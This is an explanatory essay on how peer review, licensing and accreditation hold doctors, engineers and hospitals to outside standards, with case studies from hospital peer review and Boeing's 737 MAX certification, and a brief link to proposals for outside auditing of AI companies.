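# Peer review and accreditation: how experts are held to standards beyond their employer, and what carries over to checking AI systems

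## Why professionals answer to more than their employer

Peer review and accreditation hold experts, and the institutions that employ them, to standards that the employer did not write. In peer review, qualified people judge the work of others in their field. In accreditation, an outside body inspects an institution, such as a hospital or a forensic laboratory, and declares that it meets a published standard. Doctors, accountants, engineers and forensic scientists work under some mixture of the two, and often need a state licence as well. A surgeon may be paid entirely by one hospital, but other surgeons review her cases, a public board can take away her licence, and outside inspectors decide whether the hospital keeps its accreditation.

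The companies that build the most capable AI systems face much less outside scrutiny. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and argue that people are right to be wary of companies "checking their own homework". They propose borrowing from industries with longer experience of outside checks. How much of this will work depends on what those checks do and why people needed them.

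### Work that the employer cannot judge

Hospital managers can count a surgeon's operations, the complaints against her and her costs, but they mostly cannot tell whether a patient died of bad luck or a bad decision. Clients of consultants cannot accurately judge the quality of what they have bought either, according to Gallouj (1997) in *Asymmetry of information and the service relationship*. Consultants rely on tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can fully write down, and Dawson, Watson and Boudreau (2010), in *Information Asymmetry in Information Systems Consulting*, argue that formal contracts do little to offset the advantage this gives them over the client.

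Employers may not know enough to judge an expert's work, and they also sometimes gain when the expert bends the standard. An unnecessary operation still brings in a fee, and a lenient audit keeps the accounting firm's client happy. Expert colleagues in the same organisation can make up for managers' lack of knowledge, but they can do much less about what those managers want, because the managers set their pay.

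Economists study the general problem under the name of agency theory. A principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about it, and the agent may use that advantage for himself. The usual example is a company's owner and its manager. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, argued that hiring a professional is a different sort of relationship, and listed four restraints on an expert who might exploit it:

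- Self-control is the expert's own conscience and training, as when an engineer refuses to sign a drawing that she thinks unsafe.
- Community control comes from colleagues in the same field, who can follow the work and whose good opinion an expert needs.
- Bureaucratic control is the employer's, through rules, supervisors, pay and promotion.
- Client control is the customer's power to complain, sue or go elsewhere.

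Sharma was writing about firms that hire outside professional firms. A salaried doctor or engineer is a slightly different case, but the list still applies well enough. Other people cannot observe an expert's conscience. Employers and clients have power over the expert but often cannot understand her work. Colleagues can understand it, but they may also be her friends, her competitors or people who work for the same employer. Peer review and accreditation are largely attempts to organise control by colleagues so that it works despite those ties.

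### The occupation as its own judge

The sociologist Eliot Freidson gave the fullest defence of letting colleagues judge one another's work. *Theory and the Professions* (Freidson, 1989) defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. In the two more familiar arrangements, consumers control work through the market, or a central authority controls it, such as the state or a firm's management. Freidson's later book, *Professionalism, the Third Logic*, treats occupational control as a workable third way of organising labour.

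Crafts once controlled their own work too. According to Freidson, a profession differs from a craft because its members teach abstract knowledge in a school. Schools need full-time teachers, who have time for research, so the profession produces its own innovations instead of resisting those from outside. Its members need a near-exclusive right to certain tasks, because otherwise nobody would go through the training. They also need an understanding that only members may supervise and evaluate the work.

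An occupation has to persuade the state to grant it such a right. According to Freidson, it argues that its work is too important, and too dangerous in the wrong hands, to leave to amateurs, and that its knowledge is too difficult for lay people to judge. Customers therefore cannot protect themselves by shopping around, the argument goes, and must trust the profession to protect them through "dedication, self-discipline and mutual evaluation". Peer review is thus part of a bargain in which the profession gets its monopoly and promises in exchange to watch its own members.

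Freidson did not think professions keep the bargain very well, and wrote that their performance rarely if ever matches their claims. He also complained that scholars knew a fair amount about professional associations and schools but very little about everyday practice, which is what would justify the privileges.

The bargain also holds better in some markets than in others. Professionals can mostly decide how to work when their clients are many and unorganised, but clients who are few, sophisticated and powerful decide much of it themselves. Freidson cites a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, in which the prestigious lawyers who served large corporations had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs. He adds that most engineers serve organisations rather than individuals. In *Professionalism*, Freidson therefore fears the loss of professions'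 legal privileges less than the loss of their independence to refuse when someone wants to use their knowledge purely for profit.

### The sceptical reading

Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) gives a less flattering account, describing professionalisation as a collective project to control the market for a service and turn that control into social standing. Freidson reads her as concluding that professions no longer have any real distinction apart from prestige. Four decades later, Larson (2018) stressed how such a project becomes entrenched. People build the institutions, unintentionally sustain them by taking part, and come to treat them as a step everyone must go through. An examination or inspection can therefore last even if it doesn't catch bad work.

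Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) emphasizes jurisdiction, the set of tasks that an occupation claims as its own. Freidson cites the book as an attempt to explain how occupations develop through how they establish and defend the boundaries of their jurisdictions. On this view, a rule about who may judge the work is also a rule about who may compete for it. If only physicians may judge whether a prescription was sound, nurses who want to prescribe start at a disadvantage.

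Critics in Larson's line, such as the legal scholar Richard Abel, look at how a profession limits its numbers and so raises its pay. Freidson answers that the security of the income matters more than its size. He says that talk of serving the common good means almost nothing unless people have the conditions that make it possible, including a reasonably secure living. So the protected market that sceptics object to may also let an accountant turn down a client's request. Boyce further defends the professions in *The Professions as Knowledge Exchange Systems*, arguing that professional bodies make possible exchanges of specialised knowledge that markets and managers would handle less well.

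Both readings can be true of the same institution. The founders' motives matter less than whether a given review catches bad work and whether anything happens when it does.

### Six terms

Everyday speech runs these words together, and people in different fields use them differently. Their meanings here are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Judgement of a professional's work by others qualified in the same field, against the field's standard | Two anaesthetists read a colleague's notes after a patient wakes during surgery |
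| External case review | Judgement of particular cases by reviewers who do not work for the institution where the cases arose | A small hospital sends the records of a disputed death to a surgeon in another city |
| Accreditation | A formal finding by an outside body that an institution, or a checking body, meets a published standard | Inspectors visit a crime laboratory and confirm that it meets the standard for testing laboratories |
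| Licence | Legal permission for a person to practise, which a public board can withdraw | A medical board allows a doctor to see patients, and can stop her |
| Certification | A statement by a qualified body that a person, product or management system meets a standard | A testing house puts its safety mark on an electric kettle |
| Standard of care | What a competent member of the profession would have done in the same circumstances | A competent family doctor sends a patient with crushing chest pain to hospital, not home with antacids |

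Only the licence gives a doctor permission to practise. A doctor can hold one without being certified in cardiology, and if a hospital loses its accreditation, its doctors can all still practise. Unlike the others, the standard of care is a measure for judging the care a doctor gives, and it is the one a hospital's peer review committee usually applies.

### How American medicine built the machinery

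American medicine put most of these pieces together in about forty years. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a report for the Carnegie Foundation on the medical schools of the United States and Canada. He had visited the schools himself and found many unfit to train doctors. Weak schools closed or merged in the years around the report. This is consistent with both readings above, since patients got better-trained doctors and those doctors had fewer competitors.

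In Boston at about the same time, the surgeon Ernest Amory Codman was following up with his patients long after they had gone home, to see whether their operations had worked. He recorded his failures and their causes, published them, and wanted hospitals to do the same. Many of his colleagues resented this.

The American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, took up part of the programme. Its Minimum Standard for hospitals, introduced in 1917, required an organised medical staff, proper patient records, regular staff meetings to review clinical work, and laboratory and X-ray facilities. The College sent inspectors to check. In 1951 it joined other medical and hospital associations to found the Joint Commission, which took over the inspections and still accredits hospitals. Codman had wanted to know whether patients recovered, but the inspections focused on things like records and meetings,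 which an inspector could confirm much more easily in a day.

### When the employer's hold is too strong: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both planes had a new flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions and could act on the reading of a single sensor. The main public account of how the design won approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents and official reviews.

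The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to find that an aircraft design complies with safety rules before anyone can sell the aircraft. The law allows it to delegate much of that work to a manufacturer, where a unit of employees checks designs and makes findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid the employees in its unit, then called authorized representatives, but their duty when making these findings was to the FAA.

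Regulators around the world delegate work to manufacturers in a similar way, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA had done so for more than fifty years, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had a single passenger death. The FAA planned to hand over well-understood, low-risk items and keep the novel and safety-critical ones.

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing over time, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too. The panel also found that the FAA office overseeing about 1,500 Boeing representatives had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

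Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describe four cases in which representatives knew something important and, as far as the staff could establish, did not tell the FAA. In 2013, one representative agreed with a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, which he found "catastrophic". In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which were factors in the crashes. Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work.

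In several cases no rule required the representative to pass the information on. Some representatives found the right faults and raised them with the company, so in Sharma's terms, self-control worked up to a point. But the client here was in effect the FAA, which had too few people and too little information. The representatives also had no outside body of colleagues that a worried engineer would naturally turn to, which left only the employer to check their work.

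In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives internally about pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. More than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Among the 39%, four in five had faced more than one such situation. In their comments they mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of holding two roles. The committee's chairs, DeFazio and Larsen (2019), cited the 39% and 29% figures in a letter to fellow members of Congress, and the final report of 2020 repeats them.

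Still, the figures describe only the people who answered the survey, a qualification the committee's staff leave out of one of their summaries. If the unit was then about as large as the 1,500 people the international panel counted in 2019, roughly a third replied, and those who chose to reply may not resemble the rest. Davis (2019) reported that the survey also covered staff on a range of airliners, not just the MAX, and a Boeing board member has said that an internal review found no undue pressure that would have compromised safety. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report pressure. That is a weak reply to the 29% who worried about what would happen if they reported it.

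Congress changed the law on aircraft certification in 2020 and also ordered an expert study, according to Fortune (2024). Pressure on Boeing's FAA representatives seems to have eased since then but not gone away. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on representatives at its South Carolina plant, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. In a 2019 company survey, 44% had reported undue pressure. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* reports that when Boeing asked again later, 49% said interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing’s FAA Designees* reports that nearly a quarter of the representatives in an independent survey backed by Boeing still feared retaliation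 for raising safety concerns. The questions may have differed between surveys, so small differences in their results probably mean little.

### The six parts of a review

Apart from the aircraft, this example has the same parts as every mechanism of this kind, whether it applies to a surgeon, a laboratory or an AI company.

1. A standard. For the MAX this was the federal safety rules. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with them, which the committee's staff took as evidence that the system itself was flawed.
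2. A choice of what to examine. The FAA decided which tasks to keep, and by November 2016 it had kept 12 of 91.
3. A reviewer. Here it was an engineer on Boeing's payroll.
4. A judgement, in this case a finding that a design did or did not comply.
5. A consequence. The FAA grants or withholds the certificate that a new design needs. A concern that stayed inside Boeing had no such force behind it.
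6. A check on the reviewer. The FAA's oversight office had this job. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies tended to turn up minor matters such as paperwork errors.

Each part can fail even when the others work. A knowledgeable reviewer is of little use if someone else has chosen only harmless cases for her, and a sound judgement changes nothing if it has no consequences. Consequences are easy to leave out because having a qualified reviewer can seem like enough. Brundage and colleagues include them in their plan for AI companies. They want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of American listed companies.

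## How a hospital peer review committee handles a case

Nearly every American hospital has a peer review committee, a standing group of doctors who judge their colleagues' cases and can recommend action against them. The members belong to the medical staff, the doctors whom the hospital allows to treat patients there. Each holds clinical privileges, which are permissions for particular kinds of work, such as delivering babies or operating on the spine. A surgeon who loses her privileges keeps her licence but can no longer operate at that hospital.

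Hospitals write the procedure into their own bylaws, so it varies. Paterick (2022), in *Peer Review*, complains that without a standard process, similar allegations lead to different decisions. The usual steps are easiest to follow in a made-up case, in which a 58-year-old woman has her gallbladder removed on a Monday and dies of internal bleeding early on Wednesday.

### From the death to a score

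A hospital may open a review after a complaint, after a patient dies unexpectedly, or when a doctor's figures look unusual. Paterick also lists bad behaviour, requests for privileges and random selection. In this case, the patient's death is enough to open a review.

A nurse in the quality department usually screens the file first, using criteria the doctors have agreed on, and closes the case if it raises no question about a doctor's care. In this case, she sees that the patient's blood pressure fell for six hours before the surgeon came back to the hospital, so she passes the file to the committee.

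Screening only filters cases that somebody has flagged, and a disliked surgeon may attract more complaints than a popular one with the same results. *Conducting the Review*, legal guidance for hospitals, argues that a hospital cannot treat doctors even-handedly if it waits for problem cases to come up. It suggests compiling statistics on every doctor and following up on the outliers. For surgical complications, where indirect measures work less well, it recommends that reviewers read a random sample of every doctor's charts.

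The committee's chair then gives the file to someone who knows the operation, usually another surgeon. In a small town, that surgeon is probably either a partner or a competitor of the one under review. Lana Patch, a retired family doctor in Indiana, described one case to The Hospitalist (2021). Her committee had reviewed a general surgeon who operated on a 16-year-old girl for suspected appendicitis, found a problem in her uterus and removed it, which saved her life. A local gynaecologist, a competitor, had only criticism for the surgeon. The committee eventually found a paediatric gynaecologist from outside, who concluded that the surgeon had met the standard of care. *Documenting the Peer Review Process* suggests that all but the largest hospitals need outside reviewers for this reason.

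The reviewer reads the record and compares the surgeon's decisions with the standard of care. Many hospitals use a short scale, such as 1 for appropriate care, 2 for a minor departure and 3 for a serious one. A score alone is not much use if the case later goes to a hearing. *Documenting the Peer Review Process* says the review record should state the facts, how the care departed from accepted practice, and the actual or potential harm. In the gallbladder case, the reviewer gives a 2 because the operation was sound but the surgeon should have returned sooner. Another reviewer might well have given a different score.

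Robert Marder, a consultant who helps hospitals redesign peer review, told The Hospitalist that lenient scores are harder to deal with than harsh ones. If the first reviewer calls the care appropriate, many committees never look at the case themselves. Marder has also seen reviewers, mostly volunteers, keep files for months. By then the doctor may have made the same mistake again, and the two mistakes look like a pattern even though nobody had told her about the first.

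### The surgeon's reply and the decision

A fair committee hears from the surgeon before it votes, and her reply can change how it sees the case. David Beran, who reviews colleagues at a New Orleans hospital, told The Hospitalist about a complaint over a doctor's sarcastic remark to a nurse. The doctor explained that the nurses had known a trauma patient was coming but had sat chatting in the break room. Nobody had prepared the breathing equipment, and the patient then had a very difficult intubation. The doctor received no direct penalty.

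In the gallbladder case, the surgeon replies that the ward did not call her until the fourth hour, and the phone records support her. The committee now has to consider the ward's late call as well as the surgeon's late arrival. Beran says that faults in the hospital's systems often contribute to the cases he reviews, but that a review very rarely leads the hospital to fix them.

The committee can usually close a case or arrange teaching itself. If it wants to limit the surgeon's privileges, its recommendation goes to the medical executive committee, made up of the medical staff's leaders, and then to the hospital's governing board, which makes the final decision. The hospital must report some outcomes to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions that hospitals must consult before they take on a doctor. The Data Bank's guidance,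 *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, sets out which outcomes those are.

| Outcome | In the gallbladder case | Must the hospital report it? |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The committee closes the file | No |
| Education | The surgeon takes a course on bleeding after surgery | No, if her privileges are unaffected |
| Monitoring afterwards | A colleague reads the records of her next 20 operations | No |
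| Supervised practice | A colleague must approve or attend her operations | Yes, if it lasts more than 30 days |
| Restriction or suspension | She may not remove gallbladders | Yes, if it lasts more than 30 days |
| Loss of privileges | She may no longer operate there | Yes |
| Resignation under investigation | She leaves before the board decides | Yes |

A colleague can review a surgeon's records to spot bad decisions after the fact, or supervise her in person and prevent them. In-person supervision leads to a federal report after a month, while records review never does. A hospital that wants to protect a surgeon therefore has a reason to choose records review, even though it is the weaker safeguard.

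### Routine and for-cause monitoring

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced two kinds of monitoring in the 2000s. It had decided that reviewing doctors only when something went wrong or when their privileges came up for renewal was not enough.

In ongoing professional practice evaluation, the hospital collects data on every doctor and reviews the data at least once a year. Each department chooses its own measures, which for surgeons might include infections, returns to the operating theatre and deaths.

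Focused professional practice evaluation is a closer look at one doctor for a limited time. Hospitals use it for newly appointed surgeons, whose work they have not yet seen, and for established surgeons who want to start a new procedure. They also use it when the routine figures or a particular case raises a concern. Colleagues may then read the surgeon's charts, watch her operate or talk to the people who work with her. After the gallbladder death, the committee asks for a focused evaluation of the surgeon's next 20 operations.

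When a hospital formally reviews one doctor because of a concern about her, the Data Bank considers it an investigation, and the hospital must report her if she resigns during it. A routine check of all doctors against clear measures does not count as an investigation.

Routine figures are least useful for rare events. If the normal complication rate for an operation is 2%, a surgeon who does 50 a year can expect one complication. A surgeon with twice that rate can expect two, and a year's data isn't enough to tell them apart reliably. A committee can use routine figures to spot a doctor who never finishes her paperwork, but it still has to read cases to judge her surgery.

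### Patrick v. Burget and the 1986 Act

Suppose the focused evaluation finds four more late responses, and the medical executive committee recommends ending the surgeon's privileges. The process then becomes more like a trial, largely because of a law Congress passed after doctors began suing their reviewers.

Timothy Patrick worked as a surgeon for the Astoria Clinic in Astoria, Oregon. He turned down a partnership there in 1973 and opened a competing practice. Most of the medical staff at the town's only hospital belonged to the clinic. In 1981 a clinic surgeon asked the hospital's medical executive committee to review Patrick's work, and the committee recommended ending his privileges for poor care. A clinic partner chaired the hearing that followed. Patrick asked the panel members to testify about any bias against him, and they refused. He resigned before they decided, and sued.

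A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, which the law automatically tripled. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1986 because Oregon itself required hospitals to review their doctors. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court restored it because no state official actively supervised the hospital's decisions.

Even before the Supreme Court ruled, doctors had reason to fear serving on a committee. Congress also worried about negligent doctors. In the mid-1980s they were moving freely between states, and hospitals and licensing boards mostly knew nothing about their records elsewhere, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Govt database of bad doctors blocks public from seeing names*. The *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* addresses both problems by protecting reviewers from damages and creating the Data Bank to track doctors who move.

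To qualify for the protection, a hospital must have acted:

1. in the reasonable belief that it was furthering quality health care;
2. after a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
3. after adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that was fair to the doctor in the circumstances;
4. in the reasonable belief that those facts warranted the action.

Courts presume the hospital met all four conditions, and the doctor has to show it probably did not. Witnesses have separate protection unless they knowingly gave false information. The Act protects only against damages, so a doctor can still ask a court to order her reinstatement. It doesn't cover civil rights claims, and the government can bring its own cases.

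### Hearing and appeal

The Act also describes a hearing that automatically counts as adequate. The hospital tells the surgeon what it proposes to do and why, and gives her at least 30 days to ask for a hearing. If she does, it gives her a list of the witnesses and at least 30 days' notice of the date. She can bring a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. She receives the recommendation and the final decision in writing, with reasons.

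An arbitrator both sides accept may decide the case, or the hospital may appoint a hearing officer or panel. The hospital can't appoint anyone in direct economic competition with the surgeon. That rule addresses the problem in the Patrick case fairly directly, though it doesn't apply to the colleague who first complained or the one who scored the file.

If patients are in imminent danger, a hospital can suspend a doctor first and hold the hearing later. It can also suspend her for up to 14 days without a hearing while it investigates. *Documenting the Peer Review Process* warns that an emergency suspension is impossible to defend if the hospital has already spent months discussing the problem.

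The National Law Review's *Health Care Quality Improvement Act Immunity* describes how peer review worked in *Weiner v. St. Peter's Health*, which the Montana Supreme Court decided in 2025. The hospital had no other cancer specialist, so it sent an oncologist's cases to outside reviewers. They found that he had given a patient chemotherapy for more than ten years without a confirmed cancer diagnosis, and that the patient had died of the drugs' toxicity. The hospital suspended him at once, then held a hearing over several days. The panel recommended revoking his privileges, and the governing board agreed on appeal. He sued, and the court held that the Act protected the hospital, even though its process had taken ten years to notice the unconfirmed diagnosis. Protection under the Act depends only on what a hospital does once it acts.

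### What hospitals report

If the board takes away the surgeon's privileges, the hospital must report her to the state licensing board and the Data Bank. Any hospital where she later applies must check the Data Bank, and hospitals must repeat the check every two years for doctors already on staff. Patients cannot look her up there, because the Data Bank doesn't give doctors' names to the public.

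Doctors aren't supposed to be able to avoid a Data Bank report by resigning. A doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, or in exchange for the hospital dropping an investigation, is reported even if she didn't know about the investigation. The National Law Review's *When Resignation Equals Surrender* describes a 2023 case in which a doctor at a veterans' hospital argued that he had quit his job without meaning to surrender his privileges. The court said his intentions were irrelevant. In December 2025, another federal court upheld a report on a Maryland surgeon who had let his privileges expire while under investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025). The court held that the Data Bank did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws.

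Courts back hospitals that report, but many hospitals have never reported anyone. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, found that about 75% of hospitals had reported nothing between September 1990, when the Data Bank opened, and the end of 1993. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that almost 50% had never reported a privileges action by December 2007. The agency that runs the Data Bank gave the newest figure, roughly 45%, for Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank’* (2023). The share barely fell in the 16 years after 2007, although it should fall over time even if hospitals don't become more willing to report, because a single report permanently removes a hospital from this group.

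A hospital with no reports may have had nothing to report, especially if it is small. Singh found in *National Practitioner Data Bank* that rural hospitals were about 80% less likely to report to the Data Bank than metropolitan hospitals. Rural hospitals have fewer doctors to report, but they may also avoid reporting because losing a doctor is harder for them.

The total number of reports is low too. Before the Data Bank opened, the government expected about 5,000 reports on privileges a year and the health care industry expected 10,000. According to Public Citizen, hospitals sent about 650 a year. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so they had averaged fewer than two reports each by the end of 2007. If all hospitals had been equally likely to report, about 15% would have sent none by chance, but the actual share was three times as high. Differences in size explain some of the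 gap, but it's hard to believe they explain all of it, given how far the total fell below what the industry expected.

The Act also penalises insurers and hospitals unequally. A malpractice insurer that fails to report a payment faces a fine of up to $10,000 each time. A hospital that fails to report a doctor faces an investigation and gets a chance to correct the failure before its name is published and it loses its immunity for three years. According to the National Practitioner Data Bank's *NPDB Insights* (2025), the Data Bank asks organisations to attest that they have reported as required when they renew their registration every two years. But its spokesman told Gothamist that the agency typically responds when a hospital or a whistleblower alerts it to a problem. Hospitals that don't report therefore run little risk.

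### Sparing a colleague or an earner

At Redding Medical Center in northern California, a cardiologist and a heart surgeon ran a busy and very profitable heart programme. Other local doctors questioned how many operations the two men did. In 2002 the cardiologist told a priest, John Corapi, that he urgently needed bypass surgery. Corapi saw other doctors, who found no need for an operation, and he went to the FBI. Agents raided the hospital that October. Its owner, Tenet Healthcare, paid $54 million to settle the government's claims and $395 million to settle with 769 patients. The doctors denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

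Peer review should have caught this, because colleagues could have re-examined the test results and checked whether patients had needed surgery. But the hospital never seriously reviewed the two men's work. The two men led the departments that would have judged it, and managers had a strong incentive not to question a profitable programme.

Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in the Dallas area, injured more than 30 patients in about two years, and two of them died. In early 2012 he operated on a friend at Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano and left the man unable to move his arms and legs. Weeks later another patient bled to death after a routine back operation. The hospital let Duntsch resign that April, gave him a letter saying it had not restricted or suspended his privileges, and did not report him to the Data Bank. He moved to Dallas Medical Center, where one patient died and another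 was permanently injured within days. The Texas Medical Board suspended his licence in June 2013, and in 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring an elderly patient and sentenced him to life in prison.

After this case, the television station WFAA checked the other hospitals in Texas and found that only 238 of 662 had ever reported a doctor. Texas has since passed a law to close the "Dr. Death loopholes" (Becker's Hospital Review, *3 loopholes incentivize hospitals to not report physician safety concerns*).

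Gothamist's investigation of another doctor, the obstetrician Thomas Byrne, shows how a hospital can follow the reporting rules and still pass a problem on to the next hospital. New York revoked his licence in 1991, and he then worked in several other states. In 2004 an Oklahoma hospital suspended him and opened an investigation, then told him it had nothing to report because it had settled the matter within 30 days. At the next hospital, the medical director kept his own file on Byrne's cases in a desk drawer and ran what he called an informal investigation. After a patient suffered serious injuries, the director wrote to Byrne that he had "voluntarily" given up the right to do that operation. Court filings describe an agreement that the hospital would tell anyone who asked that Byrne had left in good standing. Byrne did not respond to Gothamist's questions.

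Robert Oshel, who worked at the Data Bank for 15 years, told Gothamist that hospital staff have warned doctors to resign before an investigation begins, and that this "happens a lot". He also said hospitals can keep a malpractice payment off a doctor's record by removing the doctor's name from the settlement.

Some hospitals break the reporting rules. The hospital group Providence paid more than $22 million to settle federal allegations of unnecessary surgery involving two spine surgeons. According to a Modern Healthcare article quoted in Mad in America's *Federal Physician Malpractice Database May Not Work as Intended*, staff had warned administrators about both men, and Providence had commissioned independent analyses of their work. Both eventually resigned, and the Justice Department said Providence had not made the reports the law required. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress,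 found that five veterans' facilities had not begun the process of deciding whether to report seven providers. Those facilities don't depend on surgeons' fees, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

Even when a hospital does report a doctor, the state medical board may not act. Public Citizen (2011) looked at 10,672 doctors listed in the Data Bank because hospitals had revoked or restricted their privileges, and found that state medical boards had taken no licensing action against 55% of them. Some of those restrictions may not have justified action against a licence, but hospitals rarely report doctors, so the cases they do report are unlikely to be trivial.

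### Punishing a rival or a critic

Doctors call a review a "sham" when colleagues or managers use it to get rid of someone for reasons other than poor care. Patrick's case is the classic example, and critics of hospital management say the same thing happens to doctors who complain about safety. Marder told The Hospitalist that he had seen people bring cases to a committee specifically to push a doctor off the staff, and had seen hospitals use peer review on people they were uncomfortable with.

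*Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* shows how hard it is to tell a sham review from a defensible one. Lawrence Poliner was a cardiologist in Dallas. In May 1998, after he apparently missed a blocked artery, his department chair told him to stop doing heart procedures while colleagues reviewed his work, or face suspension. A committee of cardiologists read 44 of his cases and found substandard care in more than half. The hospital suspended him in June. That November a hearing panel restored his privileges, but held that the evidence available in June had justified the suspension.

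Poliner argued that competitors had driven the process. A jury found that the first weeks of restrictions had wronged him and awarded him more than $360 million. The trial judge cut the sum drastically, and in 2008 a federal appeals court took away the rest. The court reasoned that, under the Act, bad motives don't matter if a reasonable reviewer with the same facts could have thought the restrictions would protect patients. Whether the hospital had broken its own bylaws didn't affect its immunity either.

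This rule can protect patients, because a competitor may be right that a surgeon is dangerous, and patients shouldn't have to wait for someone with pure motives to say so. But it also means that a court can find for the hospital without deciding whether the review was a sham, so a doctor who loses may have been a bad doctor or may have had enemies who followed the procedure. In a 2019 case that the National Law Review describes, an orthopaedic surgeon said that rivals had engineered his investigation. The court dismissed this as speculation because he had no evidence beyond his own suspicions.

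The rules on resignation can also hurt doctors who have done nothing wrong. In the *Doe v. Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), a surgeon told the Supreme Court that a hospital had assured him it was not investigating him, then reported him for resigning under investigation. This is only his account, but the Data Bank requires a report even if the doctor doesn't know about the investigation, so a doctor could easily resign without realizing it would be reported.

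Nobody knows how common sham reviews are. Committees work in private, accused doctors have a reason to call any review unfair, and lawsuits are a poor guide because motive is legally irrelevant. There is much better evidence that hospitals are too lenient with doctors, though it is indirect: the missing reports, the gap between expected and actual numbers, and disasters that patients, journalists or the FBI brought to light. Leniency is probably the more common failure, since it takes no effort and a sham review takes a lot. The same hospital can do both, for example by protecting a surgeon who brings in money and using a sham review against one who complains.

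### The case for and against immunity and secrecy

The 1986 Act limits reviewers' liability in court. State laws add a confidentiality privilege, which usually keeps a committee's minutes, scores and discussions out of malpractice suits. The dead woman's family could get her medical record and question the surgeon under oath, but they probably couldn't find out that a colleague had given her care a 2. The Act creates no such privilege in federal court, and state laws vary. But in 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

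*Legal Climate for Peer Review* explains why reviewers want protection. A doctor who loses privileges may lose a career and can sue for its value, and antitrust law can triple the damages. Even a successful defence may cost more than a small hospital or a single committee member can afford. Most reviewers aren't paid for this work, so without protection many would refuse to do it. The argument for secrecy is similar. If a frank reply to the committee could reach the family's lawyer, the surgeon would say as little as possible, and the ward staff might never learn that they had called too late.

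Critics answer that the protections have not achieved what Congress and the states wanted. The legal scholar Susan Scheutzow made this argument in *State Medical Peer Review: High Cost but No Benefit* (1999). She compared states' protections with the number of disciplinary actions their hospitals reported and found no sign that stronger protection led to more discipline. The comparison is old, and it misses committee work that doesn't lead to reported discipline, such as a quiet conversation that improves a surgeon's technique.

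Immunity seems easier to defend than secrecy. It has conditions, it leaves a wronged doctor other remedies, and in theory a hospital that doesn't report will lose it. Secrecy mostly lacks these limits. It protects honest discussion, but it also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a committee that discusses cases honestly from one that never disciplines anyone. A hospital could publish how many cases its committee reviewed and what kinds of action followed without naming a doctor or exposing what anyone said.

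### What better committees do differently

Marc Edwards, a physician who advises hospitals on peer review, has run the main national surveys of these programmes. In *Clinical Peer Review Program Self-Evaluation for US Hospitals* (2010), he asked 330 hospitals how their programmes worked and how much they thought the programmes improved care. Hospitals that scored higher on his list of good practices thought their programmes did more good. The hospital's culture mattered too. After he accounted for practices and culture, committees drawn from several specialties did no better than others. He also found that most programmes did not measure doctors' performance reliably.

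Edwards contrasts an older model of review, which looks for substandard care and assigns blame, with one meant to improve care. Programmes closer to the second model follow a consistent procedure, review enough cases to learn from them, and give doctors prompt feedback. They rate care on a scale instead of sorting it into acceptable and unacceptable, recognise excellent work, look for faults in the hospital's systems, and keep the governing board informed. In the gallbladder case, a committee using this model would still deal with the surgeon's late return, but it would spend as much time on why nobody phoned her for three hours.

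Doctors and hospitals could easily rate their own programmes too generously, so Edwards's next study used outside measures. *The Objective Impact of Clinical Peer Review on Hospital Quality and Safety* (2011) covered 296 hospitals and found that peer review and related features of the organisation could explain up to 18% of the variation in standard measures of quality and safety. That's a substantial share for something not directly involved in treating patients. But a well-run hospital probably has both better peer review and better care, and a survey like this can't show that one caused the other.

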